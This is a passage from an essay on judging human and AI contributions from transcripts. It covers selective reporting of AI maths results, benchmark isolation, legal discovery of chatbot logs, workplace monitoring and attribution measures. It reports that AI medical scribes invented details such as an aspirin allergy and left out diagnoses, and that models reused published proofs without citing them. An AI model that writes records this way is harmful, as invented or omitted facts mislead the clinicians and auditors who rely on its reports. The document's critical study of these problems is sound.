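| Success rate in one session | 1 session | 3 sessions | 10 sessions | 30 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Every word of the published transcript is genuine, and the provider could confirm each message. But readers will think too highly of the system if they don't know about the other nine sessions.

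The size of the error depends on what the reader is trying to find out. A reader might want to know whether the system solves this problem 90% of the time or only 10%. If the mathematician had announced a single session in advance and it had succeeded, that success would be nine times as likely at the 90% rate as at the 10% rate. If she runs ten sessions and publishes the best, a system with the 90% rate is almost certain to give her a success, and one with the 10% rate does so 65% of the time. The published success is then only about one and a half times as likely at the higher rate, so it is weak evidence that the system is the better one.

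Picking the best session can also be a human contribution. If nine of the ten proofs are wrong and only an expert can tell which, the mathematician who picks out the correct one does an essential part of the work after the "unaided" session has ended.

The mathematician Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and add that announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". For their benchmark, they fixed a list of 68 open problems in advance, allowed every model $300 per problem and reported every result. The best model scored 3%, and a reader shown only its successes would not have known how often it failed.

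OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release disclosed roughly how many problems the company gave its model, but few records of how the model solved them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release contained results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and an account of the model's attempts. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these accounts "reasoning traces", because they are compressed summaries. OpenAI has said that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Readers can't check that statement against the prompts for the other 362 results, because those prompts weren't published. Many of the proofs can be checked by computer, so the missing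 records matter much more for judging the model's autonomy than for judging whether the proofs are correct.

People who publish transcripts could state how many sessions they ran, but readers would have to take their word for it. Registering each session with an outsider before it starts would provide stronger evidence, and so would a list of sessions from the provider. Neither would reveal sessions run from a second account.

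### How First Proof took over the testing

First Proof's organisers began by asking for transcripts and later ran the tests themselves. In February 2026 they released ten problems, kept their own answers encrypted, and gave the public about a week to solve them. Sharing a transcript was optional. Abouzaid and colleagues later described this batch as an informal experiment in which they did not enforce rules or grade solutions.

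It was hard to tell how much help some of the systems had received. Scientific American reported that several submissions seemed to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked, although the project's rules excluded mathematical help from people. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked how anyone could judge the human and AI shares once people were involved. OpenAI said that it had run its model with "limited human supervision". Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the company as adding that staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful in earlier attempts. A transcript of only the final attempt could include such a suggestion, but it would omit the failed attempts behind it.

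For the second batch, the organisers wanted "total clarity about prompts and human interaction", and concluded that they had to run all the tests themselves. They accepted four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs, built by university teams, that call publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours to return solutions to ten problems. It had to log its input, output and reasoning tokens, and its makers had to let First Proof publish the logs, solutions and code.

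Abouzaid and colleagues also describe how they isolated the runs. For each system, they started a new cloud machine, copied in the code and the problems, and ran the code in a container, a sealed-off environment for software. The systems could reach the internet to call their models and fetch papers, but only the operator could connect to the machine. When a run finished or reached the time limit, the organisers collected the files and shut the machine down. The rented machines cost less than $35 in total, while the models cost between $117 and $4,799 per system.

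These arrangements support the organisers' rating of autonomy as "near-guaranteed". "Near" seems right, because the organisers did not control the AI companies' servers, where the models ran. The arrangements also address much of the selection problem, because the organisers knew how many attempts there were and published the failures. Their headline figure, that at least one system solved seven of the ten problems acceptably, is still a best-of-four result, but readers can look up each system's record.

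Even these logs have gaps. One system returned nothing for the sixth problem because of a technical fault, and its log has no entry for it. ChatGPT's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry, and nobody recorded how long it took. The Princeton team reported that timeouts or a similar fault had corrupted at least four of its system's calls. Three of the four systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI does not release raw reasoning from these models, so those systems' logs could contain at most summaries of it and token counts, unless the company made an exception.

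A log can show that a system downloaded a paper during the session, but not that the model absorbed it in training, even if the organisers control the run. Some solutions to the second problem followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz so closely that they reused its labels, yet they did not cite it. On the first problem, referees suspected that two systems had drawn on another mathematician's work, but could not be sure. The referees noticed the borrowing because they knew the literature.

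Control also limits which systems First Proof tests. It tests only publicly available models, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers turned down offers to test AI companies' most advanced internal systems. The companies still decide which records to release with results from those systems.

The organisers kept the same approach for their next benchmark. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) specifies one attempt per question and links to the raw logs, the code and the referees' reports. First Proof (2026) announced that five systems took part between 2 and 5 October, with no human input. The best solved nine of the ten problems.

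### When a summary replaces the transcript

Few auditors have time to read a long transcript, so a summary is tempting. Fox and colleagues could compare summaries with the original conversations in their audit of AI scribes, products that process a medical consultation and draft the clinical note for a clinician to sign. The researchers put the same 142 consultations through three scribes and collected 565 notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient. Some used actors, and the researchers wrote 40 of the scenarios themselves.

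An AI model compared every note with its transcript, looking for a different kind of mistake each time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. The researchers set aside those it rated unimportant, which left 5,898. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 findings that remained were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Many of them repeat each other, and by one estimate there are about 265 distinct errors.

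Some of the errors were details that the consultations did not support. In one consultation, the clinician mentioned a thumb splint, immediately retracted it and chose a wrist brace. Two of the scribes recorded that the patient had received the thumb splint. Two scribes also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In another case, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. The patient had chest pain, which a doctor might well want to treat with aspirin.

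Omissions made up 23% of the findings. One scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient but kept the advice that followed from it. Someone who reads only the note is unlikely to notice such a gap.

The figure of 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the checking was. Fox and colleagues had the same checking model review a sample of 1,295 possible errors under a more lenient instruction about what to count, and the share it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Human checks don't settle which standard is right. Two clinicians between them upheld 32 of 33 confirmed findings, but they also judged all 13 rejected findings they saw in the same sittings to be real errors. Either the strict standard misses many real errors, or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker shows them.

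The scribes also worked without patient records, which in a clinic might have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. None of these figures measures how often an AI system will misreport a typed conversation, but an auditor can learn more from the types of error. For example, an end-of-session summary of the waiting-times chat might say that the analyst used a start year she had considered and rejected, or leave out her question about the largest improvement. Either error would mislead an auditor about who decided what.

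Fox and colleagues could find the scribes' mistakes only because they still had the transcripts. A firm that keeps the summary of a conversation but deletes the transcript can no longer check the summary against what was said. The transcripts were incomplete too, since some answers were inaudible, but a visible gap in a transcript is easier to deal with than something invented and stated as fact in a note.

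### Raw and annotated transcripts

One reasonable argument against publishing conversations in full comes from an essay by the technology publisher O'Reilly, which recommends that people show colleagues how they worked with AI but annotate the conversation first. It suggests adding a sentence or two of context at the start, a note where the direction changed, and a brief explanation of what the person rejected and why. These notes show where the person's judgement shaped the work, which a stranger could easily miss in a long exchange. The essay was written with Claude, and a closing note offers the full transcript on request, describing it as "longer, messier, and significantly less useful" than the essay.

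Dilip Ramírez wrote an essay with Claude and published the whole exchange in *The conversation that became the essay*. The transcript is about 125 pages long and includes his typing errors, contradictory instructions and moments of confusion. He published it because he had made specific claims about who contributed what. For example, he had written that Claude came up with one of the essay's main ideas and that he had kept its wording, but that the decision to reframe the essay around governance was his own. Readers can check these claims against the transcript.

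The two practices work better together. Annotations organize a raw log, but the person who writes them has an interest in how the work looks. The waiting-times analyst could annotate her chat with "chose 2019 as the last normal year" and not mention the message in which she asked for the largest improvement. With the raw text attached, a reader could find that message and object. A reader can check an annotation in seconds if it gives the number of the message it describes, but checking a general statement about 125 pages may take hours.

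Offering the transcript on request is a weaker arrangement. It saves readers from the clutter and may keep confidential material private, but the author holds the only copy and could edit it before sending. Depositing a hash of the transcript when the work is published would let readers detect any later edits.

Neither author tested whether readers open the transcript or whether it helps them judge the work. Their examples show that both forms are practical for an essay, where one person mostly talks to one AI system. They show less about projects with dozens of sessions, where even an annotated record could be too long to read.

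### Attaching sessions to code

Programmers usually store their work in a version-control system such as Git, which is a natural place to keep such records. Git saves a program's history as a series of changes called commits, each with an author, a date and a message, though the programmer can set all three on her own machine. If a tool attaches the AI session to the resulting commit, a reviewer who doubts a line of code can open the conversation that produced it instead of searching through months of chats. HAIDL makes a similar link on a smaller scale by connecting a request to the notebook cell from which the student made it.

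The link also makes some of the human's work visible. Suppose the analyst asks an AI agent for a script that calculates the fall in waiting times from three starting years, 2017, 2018 and 2019, and then commits a version that keeps only 2019. A reviewer who compares the two scripts can see that someone removed two calculations after the session ended.

But a commit records only work that somebody decided to keep. If the analyst runs one session for each start year and commits only the script for 2019, the other two sessions have no commit to attach to. The reviewer will find a conversation attached to every line of code, but no sign that the analyst tried any other year.

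## How people change their behaviour when their work is recorded

If the waiting-times analyst knows that an auditor will read her chat, she will probably work out the largest improvement in her head instead of asking about it. The auditor will then get the wrong impression of how she chose 2019, even though her log is complete and unaltered.

A transcript is good evidence because people write it while they are working, without thinking about a reader. Once someone uses transcripts to judge them, even honest people start writing for the judge. They tidy their questions and keep half-formed doubts to themselves. This pressure grows with the stakes of the audit, so transcripts may be least informative in high-stakes audits, where auditors most need them.

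### Good reasons for bad records

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel made a version of this argument in a 1967 chapter, which a German journal republished in 2000 as *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*. He and his colleagues tried to use the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles to learn how it chose which applicants to treat. The files lacked much of the information they needed. After a first attempt, the team began requiring a sociology degree of the people extracting the data, let them draw inferences and encouraged them to search hard, but many gaps remained.

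Garfinkel concluded that staff left gaps in the clinic's files because the gaps suited them, so better forms or more diligent staff would not have solved the problem. Collecting details for an unknown future study takes time away from patients. Clinicians also wrote for colleagues who knew the clinic well enough to understand a brief hint. Above all, the clinic might one day have to use the file to show that it had treated a patient properly. Sparse notes left staff free to explain later what they had meant, without a frank and detailed file that could be used against them.

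An automatic transcript removes the first of these reasons, since nobody has to spend time writing it. It makes the last one more pressing, because the analyst can now protect herself only by saying less.

### Audit as ritual

Auditing has spread rapidly in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* argues that much of this checking gives people reassurance but little information about the work. Auditors who can't directly judge a surgeon or a teacher instead check the organisation's own systems of control, and organisations respond by producing whatever those checks require.

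Power describes two ways auditing can go wrong. Staff may carry on as before and produce the paperwork separately, like an analyst who does her work in one chat and files another. Or the audit may change the work itself, so that people prefer tasks that leave a good record. An analyst might then stop testing awkward alternatives because she would have to explain each one.

The thesis has critics, including Maltby (2007), who rejects even the label in *There is no such thing as audit society*. Others asked what keeps these effects going. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) points to a model he developed two decades after the book, in which producing an audit trail gradually shapes the people and organisations that produce it. His argument shows how an audit can become empty, but not how often that happens.

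The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, the FOMC, provides a rare before-and-after comparison. Staff taped its meetings to prepare the minutes, and most members thought the tapes were then erased. In 1993 they learned that transcripts had survived, and the Fed agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with veterans. After the change, the newer members brought more data to the discussion of the economy but engaged less in the debate about what to do. The researchers judged that the gain from better preparation outweighed the loss of debate.

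### Performance and stress under electronic monitoring

Psychologists have studied workplace monitoring for decades, and the average effects are small. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 independent samples.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
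| Stress | 0.11 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as loafing or breaking rules | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress between workers.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues found that workers had more positive attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose brought no gain in performance. Their 2022 published version covered 94 samples and 23,461 people. It found no evidence that monitoring improves performance at all, and monitoring was associated with higher stress, whatever form it took.

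The link between monitoring and rule-breaking could run in either direction, since employers may watch troublesome workers more closely. Thiel and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of monitoring in an experiment reported in *Stripped of Agency*. They told half of about 200 US employees that they were under electronic surveillance, then gave everyone tasks and a chance to cheat. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more. The researchers attribute this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their conduct.

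These figures suggest that recording does not transform everybody's work. But they are averages, so they could miss changes among the few people with something to hide, who worry an auditor most. The studies also measured output and mood, not whether the records became less candid.

### Telling composing from copying

Some schools and universities now ask students to write in software that records their keystrokes or saves a document's version history, so that a teacher can replay how an essay was written. Someone composing tends to pause before sentences, go back to insert words, and delete whole phrases, while someone copying from another window types more steadily from beginning to end.

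Software can detect this difference very well under favourable conditions. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, Crossley and colleagues (2024) trained a program to tell composed essays from transcribed ones, and it did so with 99% accuracy. In *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, Kundu and colleagues (2024) compared unaided writing with AI-assisted writing. Their detector was right 75% to 86% of the time when they trained and tested it under matching conditions, and 52% to 81% when the conditions differed.

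In a classroom, that drop would lead to many more innocent students being flagged. Suppose 20 of 200 students copy their essays, and the software is equally accurate for students who copied and those who didn't. At 99% accuracy, it flags all or nearly all of the copiers and about two innocent students. At 80%, it flags 16 copiers and 36 innocent students, so more than two-thirds of the students it flags are innocent.

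A version history has less detail. It can show that a paragraph appeared all at once, but the student may have pasted it from her own notes. No record of typing shows where the ideas came from. A student who writes up a chatbot's outline in her own words will appear to have composed the text, and one who types up her own handwritten draft will appear to have copied it. People can also fake these records, and those who have copied have the most reason to try.

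### ChatGPT logs in court

Many professionals fear that an opposing lawyer will read what they write. In a US lawsuit, each party can demand relevant documents from the other, including saved chats, through a process called discovery.

The largest dispute so far concerns OpenAI's records. News organisations and authors are suing the company for training its models on their work without permission. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, an obligation that lasted until September. The court later ordered it to hand over a sample of logs, which National Law Review's *Your AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* puts at 20 million. Susskind's *Discoverability of AI Data* (2026) reports that the magistrate judge thought anonymising the logs and restricting access to them sufficiently protected users' privacy. A second judge upheld the order in January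 2026.

The same magistrate judge refused to make The New York Times produce records of its staff's AI use, because they were not relevant to the central issue and the newspaper would have had to check more than 80,000 entries for confidential legal material. The court estimated that this would take over 1,300 hours and could cost more than $1 million. Disclosing a full log can therefore be expensive even for an organisation with nothing to hide.

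Courts may also penalise the absence of a log. In a pollution case against Shell, the historian Naomi Oreskes, an expert witness for the Conservation Law Foundation, used GPT-4o to choose which documents to review. In November 2026 a federal judge held that her team's prompts were part of the basis for her opinions and that the foundation must disclose them, as Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains. The foundation had already argued that the prompts do not exist because nobody stored them, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. The ruling supports keeping transcripts, because an opponent can't check how the AI narrowed the evidence without knowing what it was asked to look for.

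### Whether chats with an AI are privileged

Two legal protections can let people withhold documents from an opponent. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit.

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, used Claude to work out possible defences after he learned that he was under investigation. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to use chats for training and disclose them to third parties. Heppner's lawyers also had not told him to use Claude,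 and Rakoff suggested that the outcome might have been different if they had. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and warn that it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide.

Civil courts have since protected similar chats as work product in four decisions, according to *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026).

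| Case | Who used the AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Warner* (Michigan, February 2026) | A plaintiff representing herself | Chats protected |
| *Morgan* (Colorado, March 2026) | A plaintiff without a lawyer | Analysis protected, but he had to name any AI platform that received confidential material |
| *Tate* (Texas, June 2026) | A company with lawyers | Most chats protected, but the company had to list the discovery documents it had shared with ChatGPT |
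| *Assini* (New York, June 2026) | A defendant representing himself | Court blocked a demand to OpenAI for his entire account |

These courts reasoned that a litigant gives up work-product protection by showing material to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will see it, and that typing into a chatbot does neither. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* suggests that the real difference from *Heppner* is whether the user acts as his own advocate. That explanation doesn't fit *Tate* well, because the company had lawyers. The wording of the Texas rule, which protects material prepared "by or for a party", probably mattered more.

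None of this would help the waiting-times analyst. She wrote her chat as part of her ordinary job, not to prepare for a lawsuit or get legal advice, so if someone later sued the hospital over its figures, they could probably obtain her question about the largest improvement.

### Lawyers removing AI notetakers

AI notetakers join video calls and transcribe everything. Jeffrey Gifford, a corporate lawyer in San Antonio, removes them before his meetings start. The Star's *All those AI notetakers?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes lawyers' fear that a joke, an exaggeration or a remark someone corrected a moment later could resurface in a lawsuit. A notetaker might also transcribe "does matter" as "doesn't matter", and years later nobody would remember which was said.

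Another lawyer, Doug Raymond, wants board minutes to be accurate but also to have "the emphasis that the board would like", a wish Garfinkel's clinicians would have recognised. He says his clients have largely stopped using notetakers for minutes, or "if they're doing it, they're not fessing up". These are lawyers' impressions rather than a count of meetings, but they match the objection's prediction that people will still have the discussion and leave a thinner record of it.

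An auditor would want to see some of what people want to keep off the record. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes how an engineering firm dismissed the scientist Lindsay Waninger on a video call in 2025. The notetaker kept running after she left and later sent her the transcript, in which a participant hoped that her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination. Without the notetaker, she would probably never have known about the remark, and her former colleagues are unlikely to let a notetaker record such a remark again.

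### What recording costs in privacy

A chat log often contains information about people who never agreed to appear in it. The analyst might paste in a patient's complaint or mention that a colleague is ill. An audit could also discourage her from asking basic questions that she would be embarrassed for her manager to read. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on the growing number of Americans whose private chats have become public in court.

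Using a recording service adds another risk. Clifford Chance reports that a US court treated the notetaker company Otter.ai as a third-party eavesdropper because it used customers' meetings for its own commercial purposes. Just letting an AI agent open a folder can breach confidentiality. In December 2026 a Kansas judge ruled against Alan Tillman, a defendant who had given OpenAI's Codex access to Airbnb's confidential files without first certifying the safeguards that a court order required. Robinson (2026) reports in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* that Tillman argued the files had never left his own drive.

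### Five ways to limit the damage

Software that saves every session automatically is much better at preventing lost records than at catching someone who is trying to avoid leaving one. The analyst can't decide afterwards which sessions to keep, and with such software Oreskes's team would have had its prompts. Automatic capture also works well while people forget about it, as Waninger's former colleagues did, but people who remember it can switch to a phone or talk in a corridor.

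People may write more freely if only one trustworthy outside auditor will read the log. Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in *Tate*, where the judge read the withheld chats privately before he ruled. The public then has to rely on the auditor's word instead of the maker's, which is an improvement if the auditor is independent. But the auditor can't promise that nobody else will ever see the log. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a US judge ordered the release of ChatGPT records linked to the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, with most redactions removed, over OpenAI's objections.

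An auditor who reads a random sample of sessions instead of all of them invades less privacy and spends less time. Suppose the analyst ran 20 sessions and the auditor reads two. If only one session contains her revealing question, the auditor has a 10% chance of finding it. If ten sessions contain something similar, the chance of finding at least one rises to 76%. Sampling is therefore likely to expose a habit but will probably miss a single decisive exchange. It also doesn't protect the analyst in a lawsuit, because the other 18 sessions still exist and an opponent can ask for them.

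Short retention, such as deleting logs after 90 days, limits what can leak or end up in court. It also limits the audit, because doubts about a piece of work can take years to emerge. Historians could reassess Millikan's oil-drop experiments only because his notebooks had survived for decades. A court can also order a firm to keep logs it would otherwise delete, as happened to OpenAI. A firm that keeps nothing may also face awkward questions. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its staff and AI systems did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, notes that the memo creates no new duty to keep records but singles out arrangements under which the AI provider stores no prompts or outputs. Keeping logs until a fixed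 period for challenges has ended would be a more defensible compromise than deleting them at once.

An employer can promise to use transcripts only to check the work, never to rank or discipline staff. There is some reason to think this would help, since Ravid and colleagues found that open, less invasive monitoring is associated with better attitudes. But the promise binds only the employer. Susskind observes that courts are treating AI records like any other electronically stored information, so a judge can still order their disclosure.

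US airline pilots have a stronger promise about how recordings of their work will be used. Cockpit voice recorders run automatically and, on many aircraft, keep only the last two hours. Federal law forbids crash investigators to publish the audio and restricts what litigants can obtain, though investigators do release relevant parts of the transcript. Federal Aviation Administration rules prevent the agency from using the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. Congress and the agency wrote these protections into binding rules, which a hospital cannot do for its analysts.

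## Working out from a transcript who contributed what

Even if the waiting-times analyst keeps a complete and candid log, an auditor who wants to know what she and the AI system each contributed has to decide what counts as a contribution. It can mean the share of the words each wrote, which ideas each came up with, or how much the result would have changed without each of them. Transcripts are good evidence about the words and often useful evidence about the ideas. They contain little evidence about the difference each made, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise.

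### Words, ideas and difference made

Two invented chats from later in the analyst's project show how these can come apart.

In the chat about dates, she pastes in a 600-word section that credits a new booking system with the fall in waiting times. The AI replies that waits were already falling in March, two months before the hospital introduced the booking system. She deletes the section and writes a new one herself, crediting extra clinics that opened in February. The finished section contains none of the AI's words, but the AI's objection led her to change her conclusion.

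In the chat about clinics, she types "Compare us with hospitals that opened no extra clinics, then write it up". The system finds the figures and writes 800 words, which she uses unchanged. But the comparison, which is the best evidence in the report, was her idea.

The transcript of the chat about dates doesn't show how much difference the AI made, because it would be the same whether or not anyone else was going to check the draft. If the manager of the booking system was going to read it the next morning, he would probably have caught the mistake, and the AI saved a day. If nobody else was going to check it, the hospital would have published a false explanation without the AI.

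An auditor can test part of this question for the chat about clinics. She could give the same model the same data, ask it to explain the fall, and see whether it suggests the comparison unprompted. If it does so in nine runs out of ten, the analyst's instruction made little difference. But the auditor can't run a similar test of whether the analyst would have made the comparison without an AI, because that depends on the analyst's skills, her deadline and whether a statistician was free that week.

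The difference each party made also can't be expressed as percentages that add up to 100. If the section needed both her idea and the system's calculations, removing either would leave no section, so each party made the whole difference. If the AI caught a wrong date that three colleagues would have spotted anyway, removing the AI would change nothing.

### Google DeepMind's levels of autonomy

Mathematicians need such distinctions because readers want to know whether an AI proved a theorem or only helped. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose labels modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. They apply these labels to results from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that drafts, checks and revises proofs.

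The labels for autonomy are:

- **H, primarily human.** People produced the core mathematics. Any AI contribution was minor, such as a literature search or a routine proof that the human author could have supplied.
- **C, human-AI collaboration.** Both contributed something essential.
- **A, essentially autonomous.** The AI generated the core mathematics without essential human intervention, though people remain responsible for the paper.

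A separate scale rates mathematical significance, since an AI can solve a trivial problem by itself. The levels are 0 (negligible novelty), 1 (minor novelty), 2 (publishable research), 3 (a major advance) and 4 (a landmark breakthrough). Google DeepMind rated none of the results in the paper above 2.

| Result | What the AI supplied | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas for constants called eigenweights | All the mathematics | A2 |
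| Erdős problem 1051 | The solution | A1 |
| Inequalities about independent sets | The strategy for the main proof | C2 |
| Time bounds for an algorithm used in decision problems | A better bound for one step | H2 |

These ratings mostly reflect who came up with the ideas. For example, the eigenweights paper gets an A even though a person wrote its final text.

Level H also takes into account the difference the AI made, since it depends on whether the human authors could have supplied the AI's part themselves. The paper on decision problems shows how hard that is to judge. Several mathematicians had already proved a bound that was good enough for the algorithm, and Aletheia then found a better one than any person or other AI system had managed. Feng and colleagues rate the paper H, partly because they think the human authors could have supplied the AI's contribution. They may be right, since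 the human authors had little reason to improve a bound that already worked. But none of those authors had improved it, and the transcript can't show that they would have.

The A ratings for Erdős problems leave out some human work. Aletheia attempted 700 problems listed as open and returned 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians could mark 200 of these right or wrong, and only 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Feng and colleagues justify the A by saying that people only corrected minor inaccuracies. That is fair if the rating is meant to show where the mathematics came from. Someone who wanted to know what it took to get the results would also count the work of the experts who sorted through the wrong answers.

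As in First Proof, an AI's idea may come from outside the log. For four of the 13, the researchers later found an independent solution in the literature. They searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it had not taken its answer directly from the published one. They concede that the model might still have absorbed the solution in training, and call this danger "subconscious plagiarism".

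### A Human-AI Interaction Card

A rating describes a project in only two characters, so Feng and colleagues propose giving readers a *Human-AI Interaction Card*, a short table of the main exchanges, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs.

One card covers a paper by Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo about independent sets, which are sets of points in a network with no two directly connected. It has five entries:

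1. The humans ask for a proof of an inequality.
2. Gemini 3 Deep Think returns a fully correct solution.
3. The humans ask about a harder extension.
4. Aletheia returns a proof outline with the crucial ideas, including several key lemmas.
5. The humans work out the details and devise new, simpler proofs.

This shows why the paper is rated C. The AI supplied the overall plan and the mathematicians turned it into a rigorous proof, which reverses the usual arrangement. The card also makes checking easier. For example, it credits the first solution to Gemini 3 Deep Think, while the main text of Feng and colleagues credits Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A raw log with the model version would show which is right.

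The card doesn't cover what other systems could have done, but the researchers report some evidence elsewhere in the paper. Several other models also solved the first problem. On the extension, Lee and Seo gave other models the same prompt and found only Aletheia's answer useful, so using Aletheia rather than those models made a difference. We don't know how far the two mathematicians would have got alone.

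Feng and colleagues also discuss a harder case, in which talking to an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea but the AI makes no mathematical contribution of its own. They would rate this H, even if the research might never have happened without the AI. Mathematicians treat each other similarly, thanking a colleague for a stimulating conversation without making her a co-author. But the rating would mislead someone who wanted to know how useful AI is to mathematicians, because it leaves out this kind of help.

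A rater's incentives can also bias the rating. Feng and colleagues observe that AI's proponents have obvious reasons to exaggerate what it can do, and that mathematicians now have a "somewhat perverse incentive" to overstate its part in their own work, because this brings publicity. Students and the waiting-times analyst have an incentive to understate AI's part. An auditor should therefore ask what each author stood to gain before deciding which way a label is likely to be wrong.

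The proposal suggests that authors publish at least the most important raw prompts and outputs for results rated C or A. Authors who decide that an AI merely inspired them would rate their work H and could keep the conversation private, but readers would need that conversation to check the rating.

### AI models as graders

Interaction cards take time and expertise to write. Software can label thousands of conversations with little effort, but someone still has to show that the labels are right.

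The tool in *LLMography* uses an OpenAI model to read and score conversations. Its developer tried it on conversations from 19 final-year engineering students, who had agreed to the audit. The conversations averaged 86.8 out of 100 for human direction, 81.9 for prompt quality and 72.8 for auditability. The tool labelled 14 of them as co-produced by human and AI, three as AI-assisted but directed by the human, and two as involving minimal AI assistance. It labelled none as AI-dominant or insufficiently traceable, although one had only a single turn.

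The study takes the high direction score of 86.8 as a sign that the students were guiding the AI, but the tool produced that score, so it can't also be evidence that the tool works. Testing the tool would require a separate measure, such as having experienced teachers score the same conversations without seeing its results, or having students complete tasks in which the researchers had fixed the division of labour in advance. The second test would be better because a teacher reading the transcript can make the same mistake as the model, such as giving a high direction score to a student who pasted in detailed instructions written by another chatbot.

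*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used automatic labels on a much larger sample of 249,834 conversations, randomly drawn from two weeks of Anthropic's Claude.ai in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic ran the labelling itself and gave the Stanford researchers only grouped results. In 72% of the conversations, the label was "human leads, AI assists". In 18.2%, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input. That share ranged from 58.7% for making presentation decks to 4.2% for fixing consumer hardware.

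The researchers checked Claude Haiku 4.5's labels against their own on a small sample of ten conversations for each kind of label, taken from WildChat, a public collection of chats. The two sets of labels agreed 56% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the model's instructions until it labelled the whole sample correctly.

Ten correct answers are weak evidence, because a model that is right only 74% of the time gets ten out of ten about once in 20 attempts. They are even weaker evidence here because the researchers had adjusted the instructions to fit the same conversations. A later test on 10,000 WildChat conversations examined whether the labels varied between conversations, not whether they were correct. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check the labels on the Claude.ai data directly, and they expect some misclassification.

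A larger sample would not fix the wording of the instructions. The model was to choose "human leads, AI assists" if the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task", but an AI can need someone's input without being led by them. When a chatbot helps to fix a printer, the user has to report which light is blinking, but the chatbot may be deciding every step. This could partly explain why hardware troubleshooting appears to be under such strong human control. The definition of an equal partnership is even harder to apply, because it requires the pair to outperform either alone, and the conversation contains no record of either working alone.

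The 72% is therefore better evidence that most people keep supplying information and instructions than that they supply most of the ideas.

### An information-theoretic measure

A formula can avoid asking a model for its opinion. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from how surprising a text is to a language model. If a model gives the text y a probability p(y), its *surprisal* is S(y) = −log₂ p(y), measured in bits. Each extra bit means that the text is half as likely. The human input x, such as a prompt or a draft, usually makes the output easier to predict and so reduces its surprisal to S(y|x). The human contribution is the proportion by which it falls:

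human contribution = (S(y) − S(y|x)) / S(y)

Suppose the 800 words from the chat about clinics have a surprisal of 2,000 bits, and the analyst's instruction lowers this to 1,900. Her contribution is 100/2,000, or 5%. If she had instead pasted in a full draft for the AI to polish, the output would have been much easier to predict, and her share might have been 90%. Xie and colleagues found that the measure could distinguish larger from smaller human inputs in several kinds of writing.

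The 5% is a reasonable measure of how much she determined the wording, but it is much too low for her share of the ideas, because the comparison that made the section worthwhile took only a few words to express.

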